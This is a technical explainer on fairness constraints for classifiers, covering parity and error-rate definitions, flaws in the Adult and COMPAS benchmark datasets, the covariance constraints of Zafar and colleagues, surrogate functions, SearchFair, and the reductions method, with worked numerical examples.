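# Fairness constraints in classifier training: how they work and whether they improve equity in practice

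## What a fairness constraint is and how its success is measured

A fairness constraint sets a limit, during training, on how much a classifier's decisions or errors may differ between groups of people. Banks, hospitals and public agencies use classifiers to help decide who gets a loan, a treatment or a service. A model that learns from past records may select one group far more often than another, or make more mistakes about it, and a constraint is one way to limit these differences. Designers of educational tests worked with similar criteria in the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan. Computer scientists took up the idea in the late 2000s.

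Deleting race or sex from the data is not enough to make a classifier fair, because other features together carry the same information. For example, a person's sex can be predicted fairly reliably from a whole browsing history, though hardly at all from a visit to one website, and a model can learn this pattern without anyone intending it.

### From a loan application to a group rate

Suppose a bank has to approve or refuse loan applications. It knows features of each applicant, such as income and debts, and it knows the outcome y for past borrowers, where y = 1 means that the borrower repaid. Training produces a model that gives each applicant a score, which rises with the estimated chance of repayment. The bank picks a threshold and approves everyone who scores above it. The score and threshold together make up the classifier, whose decision ŷ is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Unconstrained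 training seeks to minimize the average prediction error on past borrowers, regardless of which borrowers the errors affect. The protected attribute, A, is the characteristic, such as race or sex, that defines the groups to compare.

Demographic parity means that every group has the same approval rate:

P(ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equal opportunity looks only at people who would in fact repay. They should get loans equally often whichever group they belong to, so the groups need equal true positive rates:

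P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, A = a) = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, A = b)

Equalised odds keeps that condition and also requires equal false positive rates, which are measured among people who would default (y = 0). In some applications, the "positive" prediction is the unfavourable one. When a court tool predicts re-arrest, a false positive is the error that hurts the defendant, whereas in lending it is a loan to someone who cannot repay.

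Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced equal opportunity and equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A bank could satisfy parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. And if the groups repay at different rates, parity rules out a classifier that never makes a mistake. Both objections are sound, but they depend on the recorded outcome being a decent measure of who deserves the loan. If the records reflect past injustice, equal error rates measured against them are a much weaker sign of fairness. Parity has an advantage in that case because it does not use the recorded outcome, though this is a weakness when the records are good.

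The definitions also collide. Call the share of a group that truly has the outcome its base rate, p. The group's approval rate is then

TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose equalised odds holds, so that both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR. Subtract one approval rate from the other and what remains is

(TPR − FPR) × (p_a − p_b)

Parity requires this to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. A classifier with equal TPR and FPR approves good and bad borrowers equally often, like a lottery. *Classification* proves the same result for scores. It also shows that when base rates differ, even the best possible score will generally have unequal error rates across groups. Such a gap after unconstrained training therefore doesn't prove that someone made a statistical mistake.

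### A worked example

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants. Group A has 500 qualified applicants and group B has 300, and the bank can tell exactly who is qualified. The table shows the results of four policies if the bank always takes qualified people first.

| Selected from A / B | Approval gap | TPR in A / B | FPR in A / B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 / 300 | 20 points | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% |
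| 400 / 400 | 0 | 80% / 100% | 0% / 14% | 90% |
| 300 / 300 | 0 | 60% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 90% |
| 500 / 500 | 0 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 29% | 90% |

The perfect classifier, in the top row, meets equal opportunity and equalised odds but has a parity gap of 20 points. Selecting 400 applicants from each group closes that gap, but it also rejects 100 qualified people in A and approves 100 unqualified people in B. The result is 200 errors among 2,000 applicants and a new 20-point gap in true positive rates.

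The other two rows are less often discussed. Approving 300 from each group reduces accuracy by the same amount as approving 400 or 500, but 200 qualified people in A lose their loans and nobody in B gains one, a case of levelling down. Approving 500 from each happens to satisfy both parity and equal opportunity, but gives 200 loans to people in B who will not repay. Neither a constraint on the approval gap nor accuracy distinguishes these policies, though the applicants presumably would.

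### The training problem, and why it is awkward

Written generally, constrained training looks for model parameters θ that solve

minimise (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) subject to |r_a(θ) − r_b(θ)| ≤ ε

Here f is the model, the sum runs over the n training examples, r is the rate that the chosen definition compares (approvals for parity, true positives for equal opportunity), and ε is the slack, the largest difference allowed. Equalised odds needs two such conditions. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) calls conditions of this type rate constraints and shows that many other goals, such as a minimum recall in one country, fit the same form.

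The quantity r is hard to optimize with gradient descent, which most modern models use to learn. Gradient descent calculates how the objective would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves the parameters a small step in the direction that helps. Average loss changes smoothly with these steps, but an approval rate depends on how many people score above the threshold. A tiny parameter change shifts every score a little, but usually nobody crosses the threshold, so the rate stays the same and its gradient is zero. When somebody does cross, the rate jumps, by a tenth of a percentage point in a group of 1,000, and the gradient is undefined at the jump. Either way, the calculation doesn't show which direction would narrow the gap.

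The usual solution is to optimise a smooth surrogate in place of the rate. But as Cotter and colleagues point out, a model that meets the smooth version of the limit may miss the original, or satisfy it by more than required and lose accuracy unnecessarily. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) limit the difference in average loss between groups, which is continuous and so easier to work with. But two groups can have the same average loss and quite different approval rates, so a researcher who uses this constraint still has to measure the rates afterwards.

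A penalty replaces the limit with an extra term in the objective, the group difference multiplied by a fixed weight c, so that training minimises error + c × gap. In the loan example, each point cut from the gap lowers accuracy by half a point, all the way from a gap of 20 points down to zero. Training therefore leaves the whole gap in place if the weight is below 0.5 and closes it completely if the weight is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, those two policies and every one in between tie, so no weight singles out a gap of 10 points. A constraint with ε = 0.10 does produce that gap, with 95% accuracy.

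The complaint applies beyond this toy case. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that a penalty weight sets the trade-off between accuracy and the requirement, but not the level of the requirement. Developers then have to find a usable weight by trial and error, with a full training run for each attempt. The paper also argues that constraints help accountability, because loosening a stated limit is visible, while lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning. That claim seems worth checking against practice. The paper accepts that penalties suit goals that are matters of degree, and that constrained problems can be hard to solve.

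Constraints and penalties are both in-processing methods because they change the training procedure. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for example by transforming the features so that they no longer reveal group membership. Post-processing changes a trained model's outputs, most simply by setting a separate cut-off for each group. In-processing requires access to the raw data and the training code, whereas post-processing can be applied to a model that somebody else built. However, separate cut-offs openly use group membership when decisions are made, and many people object to that.

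### Difference or ratio

The constraint above limits the difference between two rates. One could limit their ratio instead, as in the "80% rule" from American discussions of discrimination law, under which one group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the other's. The choice matters, as Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) show in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, a paper from the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability.

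Their example is a tool that wrongly labels 2% of Black defendants and 1% of white defendants as high-risk. The difference is one percentage point, which would pass almost any limit in use. The ratio is one half: innocent Black defendants face twice the risk of the wrong label. The relation between the measures is simple. Let the ratio gap be one minus the smaller rate divided by the larger. Then

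ratio gap = difference ÷ larger rate

Since no rate exceeds 1, the ratio gap is never smaller than the difference. Capping the ratio gap at 0.2 therefore also keeps the difference to at most 0.2, but a cap on the difference barely limits the ratio when both rates are close to zero. At rates of 90% and 80%, the choice of measure hardly matters, because the difference is 0.10 and the ratio gap is 0.11.

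Yeh and colleagues also drew 1.5 million random models for each of their test settings, including the COMPAS court data described below. When they removed race and its close proxies from the inputs, differences in error rates stayed small without any fairness constraint, but the ratio gap still ranged from 0 to 1. A model can therefore meet a limit on the difference without having been made fair. They also asked five sets of authors who had used one of the two measures in training why they had chosen it, and all five had chosen the difference because earlier papers did.

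They advise using the ratio unless the application gives a reason not to, and reporting both measures if the difference is used. Reporting both is clearly right. The preference for the ratio is more debatable, because a ratio depends on whether one counts successes or errors. True positive rates of 99% and 98% have a ratio of almost 1, but the same classifier's false negative rates, 1% and 2%, have a ratio of one half. The difference is one percentage point in both cases. A ratio limit therefore means little until its author says which one it applies to.

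### The datasets that keep coming back

Much of the evidence on fairness constraints comes from a few public datasets. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, reviewed more than 500 fairness papers from 2014 to mid-2021 and counted 118 uses of Adult, 81 of COMPAS and 35 of German Credit. None of these three datasets represents a real decision well.

**Adult** holds 48,842 records from a US Census Bureau survey of March 1994, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced the original survey data and found that this cut-off distorts results. In 1994 an income of $50,000 stood at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Few people in those two groups are positive cases, so a standard model reaches 85% accuracy overall but 91.4%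 for Black people and 92.7% for women, whereas the usual worry is that models are less accurate for such groups. When the cut-off was moved towards $25,000, the accuracy lost in achieving parity or equal opportunity grew considerably, so results on Adult understate the loss at a more ordinary threshold.

The **COMPAS** dataset comes from ProPublica, the news organisation that investigated a commercial risk score of that name in Broward County, Florida. It covers defendants whom the county scored in 2013 and 2014. The usual task is to predict a new offence within two years, but the data record re-arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on who offends. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found a processing error: ProPublica dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they had not been re-arrested but kept them if they had. That left 998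 extra recidivists in a file of 7,214 people and raised the two-year rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error barely changes the false positive and false negative rates of the original COMPAS score, but a new model trained on the uncorrected file learns the wrong base rate.

The false positive gap on COMPAS may come partly from training only one model. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that individual models trained on COMPAS have very different error rates by group, but that averaging over many models leaves a false positive gap of only about 1.8% to 3%, with no loss of accuracy. If so, some published improvements on COMPAS may have corrected a gap that arose by chance in a single training run. Researchers know COMPAS is a poor dataset but still use it. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the objections of Bao and colleagues, including biased labels and unreliable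 measurement, but uses COMPAS so that readers can compare its result with earlier work.

**German Credit** describes people who borrowed from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. It includes only approved applicants and deliberately over-represents bad loans. Its worst defect is in the sex attribute, which many fairness papers use. One code covers both single men and women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover the borrower's sex. Fabris and colleagues found papers still using the attribute years after a correction appeared.

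Ding and colleagues built **Folktables** to replace Adult. It is a software package that draws five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey. The tasks are to predict whether a person has an income above $50,000, has public health insurance, moved house within the past year, is employed, or has a commute longer than 20 minutes. The 2018 national versions have from about 621,000 to 3.2 million records, and each task is available separately for every state and for five years. Folktables is far larger and far better documented than Adult, and it remains in use. Kliachkin and colleagues based their 2025 benchmark on it.

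The data from Ding and colleagues share one limitation with Adult. No official uses a prediction of whether a survey respondent earns more than $50,000 to make a decision about that person, so a false negative does the respondent no harm. Researchers can use such data to test whether an algorithm does what its designers intended, which is the purpose Ding and colleagues give for them, but not whether a lender or an agency would treat people better by using the algorithm.

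### Three questions for the evidence

Checking whether the gap shrinks on the training data tests the optimisation. Because of the surrogate problem, the gap does not always shrink, and a study that reports only the surrogate does not show whether it did.

One measure of a fairness constraint's success is whether the gap between groups shrinks on new data. Ramirez and colleagues, who favour constraints, concede that a constraint met in training may not hold on other data. Part of the reason is that samples can be small. Suppose a test sample contains 50 qualified people from group A and 30 from group B, and the classifier's true selection rate is 80% for both. The measured rates will still typically differ by about 9 percentage points by chance, so a reported gap of 3 or 4 points would be very weak evidence of a real difference. The population can also change. On the folktables income task,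 Ding and colleagues found that models adjusted to satisfy demographic parity in one US state could violate it in another.

Group rates, even when measured perfectly, are not enough to show whether a constraint leaves people better off. A classifier with equal true positive rates on COMPAS flags the same share of rearrested people in each group, but if policing differs by neighbourhood, it may still flag different shares of the people who reoffended. Decisions can also change the outcomes being predicted. A school that predicts that a student will drop out may step in and prevent it, but the standard mathematics treats outcomes as fixed. *Classification* describes a company that hires at equal rates from two groups but selects carelessly from one of them. The people it hires carelessly do badly, which gives their group a poor track record that counts against its next applicants. Finding out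 whether a constraint helped requires following the people it affected to see who repaid their loans, who recovered from illness and who went without a loan or treatment.

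## Covariance constraints on linear classifiers

Unlike a selection rate, a person's distance from the classifier's decision boundary has a useful gradient. In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) based a widely used training method on this distance. A longer journal paper with the same main title (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2019) added their related work on unequal error rates. The basic method applies to linear classifiers, for which a standard solver can find the best solution.

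### From selection rates to average distances

A linear classifier multiplies each of a person's features by a weight and adds up the results:

d(x) = θᵀx

One feature is a constant 1, so its weight acts as an intercept that raises or lowers everyone's score equally. People with d(x) ≥ 0 receive the positive decision. If there are only two features, the points where d(x) = 0 form a straight line, the decision boundary, and d(x) measures how far a person is from that line and on which side. (Strictly, it is the distance multiplied by the length of the weight vector.)

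A selection rate counts the people on the positive side. Zafar and colleagues replaced the count with the covariance between this signed distance and the protected attribute z, which is 0 for one group and 1 for the other:

Cov = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ)

Here z̄ is the share of people with z = 1. Splitting the sum by group makes the formula easier to read:

Cov = z̄(1 − z̄) × (average distance in group 1 − average distance in group 0)

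A limit on the covariance is therefore a limit on the difference between two averages, and these change smoothly with the weights. For logistic regression, the training problem becomes

minimise −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) subject to −c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) θᵀxᵢ ≤ c

where p(y = 1 | x, θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θᵀx)) and c is the slack. The loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, and the two constraints leave a slab of permitted weights between two parallel planes. In a problem of this shape, any local minimum is also the global one. The same constraints work for a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. Convexity also means that each value of c corresponds to some penalty weight, known as a Lagrange multiplier, which matters for the reductions method in the next section.

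The constraint uses the protected attribute, but the classifier need not take it as a feature. A bank would then need applicants' sex or race to train the classifier, but not to decide on a loan. This was a large part of the method's appeal, because US law distinguishes explicit use of a protected attribute in decisions ("disparate treatment") from unequal results ("disparate impact"), and the method addresses both. For an attribute with several values, such as race, each group has its own pair of constraints.

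Convexity guarantees that no other weights give both a lower loss and a lower covariance, but this guarantee does not extend to accuracy and selection rates, which are what a bank or a regulator cares about. The slack c is also hard to interpret, because halving every weight halves the covariance without changing any decisions. A given c therefore does not correspond to any particular percentage-point gap in selection rates.

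### Capping the lost accuracy instead

Under US discrimination law, an employer can defend some disparity as a "business necessity", but must keep it as small as the business need allows. To match this, Zafar and colleagues also turned the problem round:

minimise |Cov| subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) L(θ*)

L is the training loss, θ* is the unconstrained solution and γ is the extra loss allowed, so γ = 0.05 permits a 5% increase. When unconstrained training has a single best solution, as logistic regression usually does, setting γ to 0 returns that same solution, although the paper presents this setting as a way to get the most fairness with no loss of accuracy.

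A finer version limits the loss for each person separately. It can guarantee that the new classifier still selects everyone the unconstrained classifier selected, which rules out levelling down for those people.

### The version for unequal error rates

To equalise false positive rates, the constraint has to count only mistakes. With outcomes coded as y = +1 and y = −1, Zafar and colleagues replaced the distance with

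g = min(0, y × d(x))

The function g is zero for anyone the model classifies correctly and minus the distance to the decision boundary for anyone it misclassifies. The false positive constraint limits the covariance between the sensitive attribute z and g among people whose true outcome is negative, and the false negative constraint does the same among people whose true outcome is positive.

The new constraint is not convex. The graph of g is a bent line, and the constraint subtracts one group's values of g from the other's, so the result has a concave part. The convex-concave procedure replaces that part with its tangent at the current weights, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats from the new solution. Each round is easy to solve, but the final answer depends on the starting point and may not be the best one.

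### What the original experiments found

The 2017 paper began with two artificial datasets of 4,000 people, half of them positive cases. The link between group and outcome was stronger in one than in the other. The selection ratio in the table is the lower group's selection rate divided by the higher group's.

| Link between group and outcome | Ratio and accuracy, unconstrained | Ratio and accuracy, constrained |
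|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 45%, 87% | 98%, 74% |
| Stronger | 24%, 87% | 99%, 60% |

With the stronger link, the classifier was only 10 percentage points more accurate than a coin toss when selection was nearly equal. Requiring it to keep selecting everyone in the favoured group who had already been selected lowered accuracy further, to 64% at a ratio of 93% with the weaker link and to 53% at a ratio of 99% with the stronger one.

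The accuracy losses were much smaller on real data. On Adult, unconstrained logistic regression reached 84.6% accuracy and selected 8% of women and 26% of men, a ratio of 0.31. The Bank dataset covers 41,188 customers and is used to predict who will take out a term deposit, with age as the protected attribute. On this dataset, the unconstrained model reached 91.1% accuracy and selected 6% of customers aged 25 to 60 but 25% of younger and older ones, a ratio of 0.24. As the covariance limit fell to zero, the ratio rose to about 1 on the training data, and the gap on test data stayed close to the gap on training data.

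Zafar and colleagues give exact figures for a variant that also uses the protected attribute as an input. It cut the gap on Adult from 18 points to 9, with 83.9% accuracy, and the gap on Bank from 19 points to 1, with 90.8% accuracy. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on Adult and 0.3 on Bank. Predicting "no" for everyone already scores 75% on Adult and 89% on Bank, so the loss on Bank was about an eighth of the unconstrained model's advantage over that trivial rule. Separate cut-offs for each group did slightly better on both datasets.

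The constraint also worked differently on the two datasets. On Adult, it moved some men out of the selected group and some women in. On Bank, it closed the gap only by removing younger and older customers from the selected group, and nobody aged 25 to 60 gained. If the decision had been about loans, this would have been levelling down.

The 2019 paper measured error rates on COMPAS and on records of New York police stops from 2012. The task with the police records is to predict whether the person stopped had a weapon. The gaps below are between Black and white people, in percentage points.

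| Data and training | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, unconstrained | 66.4% | 18 | 29 |
| COMPAS, both gaps limited, race an input | 65.4% | 2 | 3 |
| Police stops, unconstrained | 75.1% | 27 | 12 |
| Police stops, both gaps limited, race an input | 72.6% | 7 | 7 |
| Police stops, both gaps limited, race not an input | 64.2% | 5 | 4 |

The COMPAS result is good, since both gaps nearly vanished and accuracy fell by one point. Much can depend on whether the classifier may use race when it decides. On the police data, leaving race out lowered accuracy by a further 8 points and made the gaps slightly smaller.

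The constraints worked badly in one artificial example, where they brought the two groups' error rates close together by making the classifier accept almost everyone. Without constraints, the classifier was 81% accurate but had higher false positive and false negative rates in one group. Its false positive rate was 30% in that group and 7% in the other. Limiting the gaps in both types of error raised the false positive rates to 80% and 85% and reduced accuracy to 58%.

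These tests all used artificial or benchmark data. The section on four public policy problems covers a later test of the method on policy data.

### Equal averages, unequal rates

Two groups can have the same average distance from the decision boundary and very different selection rates. Suppose four people in group A have distances of +3, −1, −1 and −1, and four people in group B have distances of −3, +1, +1 and +1. Both averages are zero, because in each group the one person far from the boundary offsets the three close to it on the other side. The covariance is therefore zero, and the constraint holds even with c = 0. But the classifier selects one of the four people in A and three of the four in B.

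Raising the intercept by 2 changes the distances to +5, +1, +1, +1 in A and −1, +3, +3, +3 in B. Both averages are now 2, so the covariance is still zero and the constraint is still satisfied. But the classifier now selects everyone in A and 75% of B, so the gap has changed from 50 percentage points in favour of B to 25 in favour of A.

Zafar and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they had only observed the link between covariance and selection rates empirically. In 2019 they wrote that zero covariance does not imply equal rates, which is why they called the covariance a proxy. Equal rates do not always imply a covariance near zero either, although Zafar and colleagues maintained that they do. For example, if the distances from the decision boundary are +3 and −1 in one group and +1 and −1 in the other, both groups have a selection rate of 50%, but their average distances are 1 and 0, so the covariance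 is not zero.

*Fairness-aware Classification* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2018) gives an example in which a linear surrogate is zero while the true gap is 25 points. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) showed that the problem also occurs on real data. Lohaus and colleagues compared several methods on six datasets, repeating each experiment ten times with the limit on the surrogate set to zero. The clearest failure came on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. The task was to predict from 38 descriptive labels whether the person was smiling, with sex as the protected attribute. The table gives the demographic parity results for linear models, including SearchFair, the remedy that Lohaus and colleagues proposed.

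| Training | Difference in average score | Selection gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.51 | 25 points | 16% |
| Covariance constraint | 0.02 | 21 points | 16% |
| SearchFair | 0.42 | 2 points | 19% |

The covariance constraint nearly eliminated the difference in average score, as intended, but the selection gap barely changed. Tightening the covariance limit would not have helped, because it was already zero. SearchFair nearly closed the selection gap while leaving a large difference in average score.

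The covariance constraint did give reasonably equal selection with linear models on Adult and a Dutch census dataset, which fits the original results. On the same datasets, it did much worse with a more flexible model that can draw curved boundaries. Lohaus and colleagues explain that such a model can equalise the average scores by greatly changing the scores of a few selected people, while almost every decision stays the same. In a test on 1,000 Adult records, tightening the limit had no effect on the selection gap unless strong regularisation, a penalty on complexity, kept the model simple.

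### Searching for the point where the gap is zero

SearchFair still uses a surrogate, but only to push the model in the right direction. It solves

minimise loss(f) + λR(f) + βΩ(f)

where R is a convex stand-in for the signed selection gap, Ω penalises complexity, and λ sets how hard to push against the favoured group. In the experiments, R came from upper and lower bounds that Wu and colleagues had derived. With λ = 0, training usually favours one group, and with λ = 1 it usually favours the other. Lohaus and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the true gap changes continuously between these extremes. It must therefore pass through zero somewhere.

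A binary search for that point trains a model at the midpoint of the interval, measures the actual selection gap, keeps the half in which the gap changes sign, and repeats. Ten rounds shrink the interval to about a thousandth of its original width and require a dozen training runs.

This addresses the main objection because the search checks selection rates directly, so a model like the eight-person example above could not pass. In the experiments, SearchFair always came very close to a zero gap on test data, with both linear and flexible models. Only a non-convex method by Cotter and colleagues matched it.

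The proof concerns the gap in the whole population, but SearchFair can measure it only in a sample. Each search also closes only one gap between two groups. SearchFair finds a model with no gap, but it considers only the models produced by varying λ, so there may be a more accurate model with no gap among the others.

The most serious problem is that the guarantee does not cover accuracy. On Adult, SearchFair and every other method that achieved demographic parity did so with a model close to a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same prediction and so satisfies parity but is useless. Lohaus and colleagues give conditions under which a fair and accurate model exists, but a real dataset may not meet them.

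### Steeper surrogates and hard limits

Another remedy is to use a surrogate closer in shape to the step from rejection to selection. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, traced much of the problem to people far from the boundary. Under the covariance constraint, a person at distance 30 counts thirty times as much as a person at distance 1, though each is one selected applicant. A surrogate bounded between 0 and 1 prevents this. The usual choice is the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Multiplying the distance by a constant before applying the sigmoid makes the curve steeper. The table shows the effect on the eight people in the original example, before the change of intercept.

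| Surrogate | Average in A | Average in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance itself (covariance) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid of the distance | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Sigmoid of 10 × the distance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| True selection rate | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, combined steep surrogates with hard limits. Besides the sigmoid, they used a "smoothed step", a straight ramp from 0 to 1 with rounded corners. They limited the ratio of selection rates, so a user can directly require a ratio of at least 0.8, as in the four-fifths rule. The resulting training problem is no longer convex. A very steep surrogate is also nearly flat away from the threshold, which brings back some of the original gradient problem, although the authors report that this did not make training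 harder in their experiments.

They also state a guarantee, adapted from Yao and colleagues, that the true gap is at most ε + γ if the surrogate gap is at most ε and everyone's surrogate value is within γ of 0 or 1. The eight people above are a counterexample. With the plain sigmoid, ε is 0.12 and γ is 0.27, for a total of 0.39, but the true gap is 0.50. The two groups' averages can each be off by γ in opposite directions, so the bound should be ε + 2γ. A steep surrogate puts most people's values close to 0 or 1, but a single person near the threshold is enough to make γ large. Also, γ is known only after training, when it is easy to count the true rates instead. Lohaus and colleagues had made the same complaint about an earlier guarantee for a linear surrogate.

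The experiments are better evidence for the method. Khatti and colleagues trained a neural network with two hidden layers on the Adult dataset and a linear model on law school records, with race as the protected attribute. The selection ratio fell well short of the requested ratio with the plain sigmoid but came close with the smoothed step. When they multiplied the distances by 50, both surrogates produced almost exactly the requested ratio. A penalty was much harder to control, and on the law school data a heavier penalty did not always reduce the disparity.

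The next table gives the accuracy of the smoothed-step models on the training data. Khatti and colleagues report similar results on test data.

| Data | Ratio at least 0.8 | Ratio at least 0.9 | Same prediction for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | 90.1% | 89.9% | 89.1% |
| Adult | 81.4% | 80.8% | 75.6% |

The law school data are an easy test. The true outcomes already have a ratio of 0.78, so meeting a limit of 0.8 requires little change, and the model is only one point more accurate than predicting success for everyone. Adult is harder because its true ratio is 0.36, but the method still met the limit while remaining much more accurate than predicting the same outcome for everyone. But an average run on Adult took 380 minutes on a laptop processor, compared with 149 minutes for the covariance constraint. Khatti and colleagues argue that users save more time than this by not having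 to tune a penalty weight.

They also added a second limit, on a measure they call equal impact. With both limits set at 0.8, accuracy on Adult dropped to 75.7%. The model met both limits by selecting almost nobody. Its accuracy was 69.3% for men and 88.8% for women, while rejecting everyone would have given 69.1% and 88.8%.

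## The reductions method: fair training as a repeated game

A selection rate has no useful gradient, so the methods in the previous section replaced it with something smoother. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) uses the actual rate instead. Its method trains an ordinary classifier, measures how far apart the groups' rates are, reweights the training examples and trains again. In computer science, a reduction turns a new problem into a series of familiar ones. The method works with almost any type of classifier that can train on weighted examples. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of summaries of bias mitigation methods, the version in the Python library Fairlearn needs only the classifier's own routines for fitting and predicting.

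### From constraints to prices

Agarwal and colleagues write each fairness definition as a list of inequalities between averages. For demographic parity, every group a has two:

μ_a(h) − μ(h) ≤ ε

μ(h) − μ_a(h) ≤ ε

Here μ_a(h) is the share of group a that classifier h approves, μ(h) is the share of all applicants that it approves, and ε is the slack. Two groups therefore have four constraints. Equalised odds has the same form, applied separately to people who repay and people who default. The general version is

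M μ(h) ≤ c

where μ(h) is a list of averages, each row of the matrix M subtracts one average from another, and c is the list of slacks.

Each average has to cover a set of people that stays the same whichever classifier the bank uses. The method can equalise true positive rates because the people in group a who repaid are the same under every classifier. It can't require that approved applicants repay equally often in every group (predictive parity), because a different classifier approves different people. For the same reason, it can't require that a score of 70% means a 70% chance of repayment in every group (calibration).

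The next step combines the error and the constraints in one formula, the Lagrangian:

L(h, λ) = error(h) + Σ λ_k × v_k(h)

The term v_k(h) is the amount by which the classifier exceeds the slack in constraint k, and it is negative when the classifier is within the slack. The Lagrange multiplier λ_k is the weight on each unit of excess. It works like the weight on a penalty, except that it changes during training, while the developer sets a penalty's weight in advance.

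Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a game between a learner, who picks a classifier to minimize L, and an opponent, who picks a penalty weight for each constraint to maximize L. The opponent gains by raising the weight on a constraint that the classifier violates, and does best to set every weight to zero when all the constraints are met with room to spare. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing their choice, and the classifier has the lowest error that the constraints permit. In practice, the method caps the sum of the weights at B, which allows a small violation.

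The learner's move is ordinary classification with altered costs. Let λ_a now stand for the price on group a's rate being too high minus the price on its being too low. If group a makes up a share p_a of all applicants, approving one of its members costs

[1 if the person would default] + λ_a / p_a − Σ λ_b

where the sum runs over all groups. Refusing costs 1 if the person would repay and nothing otherwise. With two groups of equal size, the price terms amount to a charge d = λ_A − λ_B on every approval in group A and an equal discount on every approval in group B.

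### A few rounds with numbers

In the worked example, 500 of the 1,000 applicants in group A are qualified, as are 300 of the 1,000 in group B. Suppose the model's only inputs are an applicant's group and whether the applicant is qualified, the fairness constraint allows no slack, and the bound B is 10.

The exponentiated gradient algorithm keeps a running total θ_k for each constraint, starting at zero, and sets the prices by

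λ_k = B × e^(θ_k) / (1 + Σ e^(θ_j))

In round 1, all four multipliers are 10/5 = 2. They cancel out, so the penalty d is zero and the learner trains without constraints. The classifier approves everyone who is qualified, which is 50% of A and 30% of B. The overall rate is 40%, so A is 10 points too high and B is 10 points too low.

The algorithm then adds a fixed multiple of each violation to the running totals. If the multiple is 0.5, the totals for the two broken constraints rise to 0.05 and the other two fall to −0.05. The formula converts these totals into weights of 2.10 and 1.90, so λ_A is 0.20 and λ_B is −0.20. In round 2, the penalty for approving a qualified applicant in A is therefore 0.40. The penalty for refusing that applicant would be 1, so the classifier still approves them. Since the classifier and the gap stay the same, the penalty for approval rises again.

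| Round | Charge for approving someone in A | Approval rate in A / B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% / 30% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 50% / 30% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 50% / 30% |
| 4 | 1.19 | 0% / 100% |
| 5 | −0.80 | 50% / 30% |

In round 4, the charge passes 1, so the learner is penalized less for refusing qualified people in A than for approving them. The discount in B is now also large enough to outweigh the penalty for approving unqualified people. The learner therefore rejects all of A and approves all of B. This opens a gap of 100 points in the other direction, the charge and discount fall back, and round 5 restores the first classifier. The pattern then repeats every six rounds, with five rounds of the first classifier followed by one of the reversed classifier.

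The swings are this large because the model predicts repayment with certainty. If it instead estimates a probability of repayment, q, it minimizes expected loss by approving people in A when q > (1 + d)/2 and people in B when q > (1 − d)/2. With a charge of d = 0.2, the cut-offs are 60% and 40%, so decisions change only for people whose probability of repayment is near 50%. The result is very close to threshold adjustment if the learner has access to group membership; otherwise, it has to rely on other features that differ between the groups.

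### Why the answer is a mixture

Neither classifier in the example satisfies parity on its own, since one has a gap of 20 points and the other a gap of 100. The algorithm therefore keeps both. For each applicant, the bank draws the first classifier with probability 5/6 and the reversed one with probability 1/6. The approval rate in A is then 5/6 × 50% = 41.7%, and the rate in B is 5/6 × 30% + 1/6 × 100% = 41.7%. Accuracy is 90%, the same as for the policies that satisfied parity in the first section.

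No fixed rule could do this here. A fixed rule has to treat all qualified people in A alike, because the model receives the same inputs for all of them, and the same is true of the other three types of applicant. The only fixed rules with exactly equal approval rates approve everybody or nobody, and the better of these is 60% accurate. Mixing works because a mixture's error and approval rates are weighted averages of its members' rates. This also makes the problem convex, whatever type of classifier the learner uses.

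The algorithm stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by changing their choice. The guarantee is then, apart from sampling error,

error ≤ lowest error of any mixture that meets the constraints + 2ν

violation ≤ (1 + 2ν) / B

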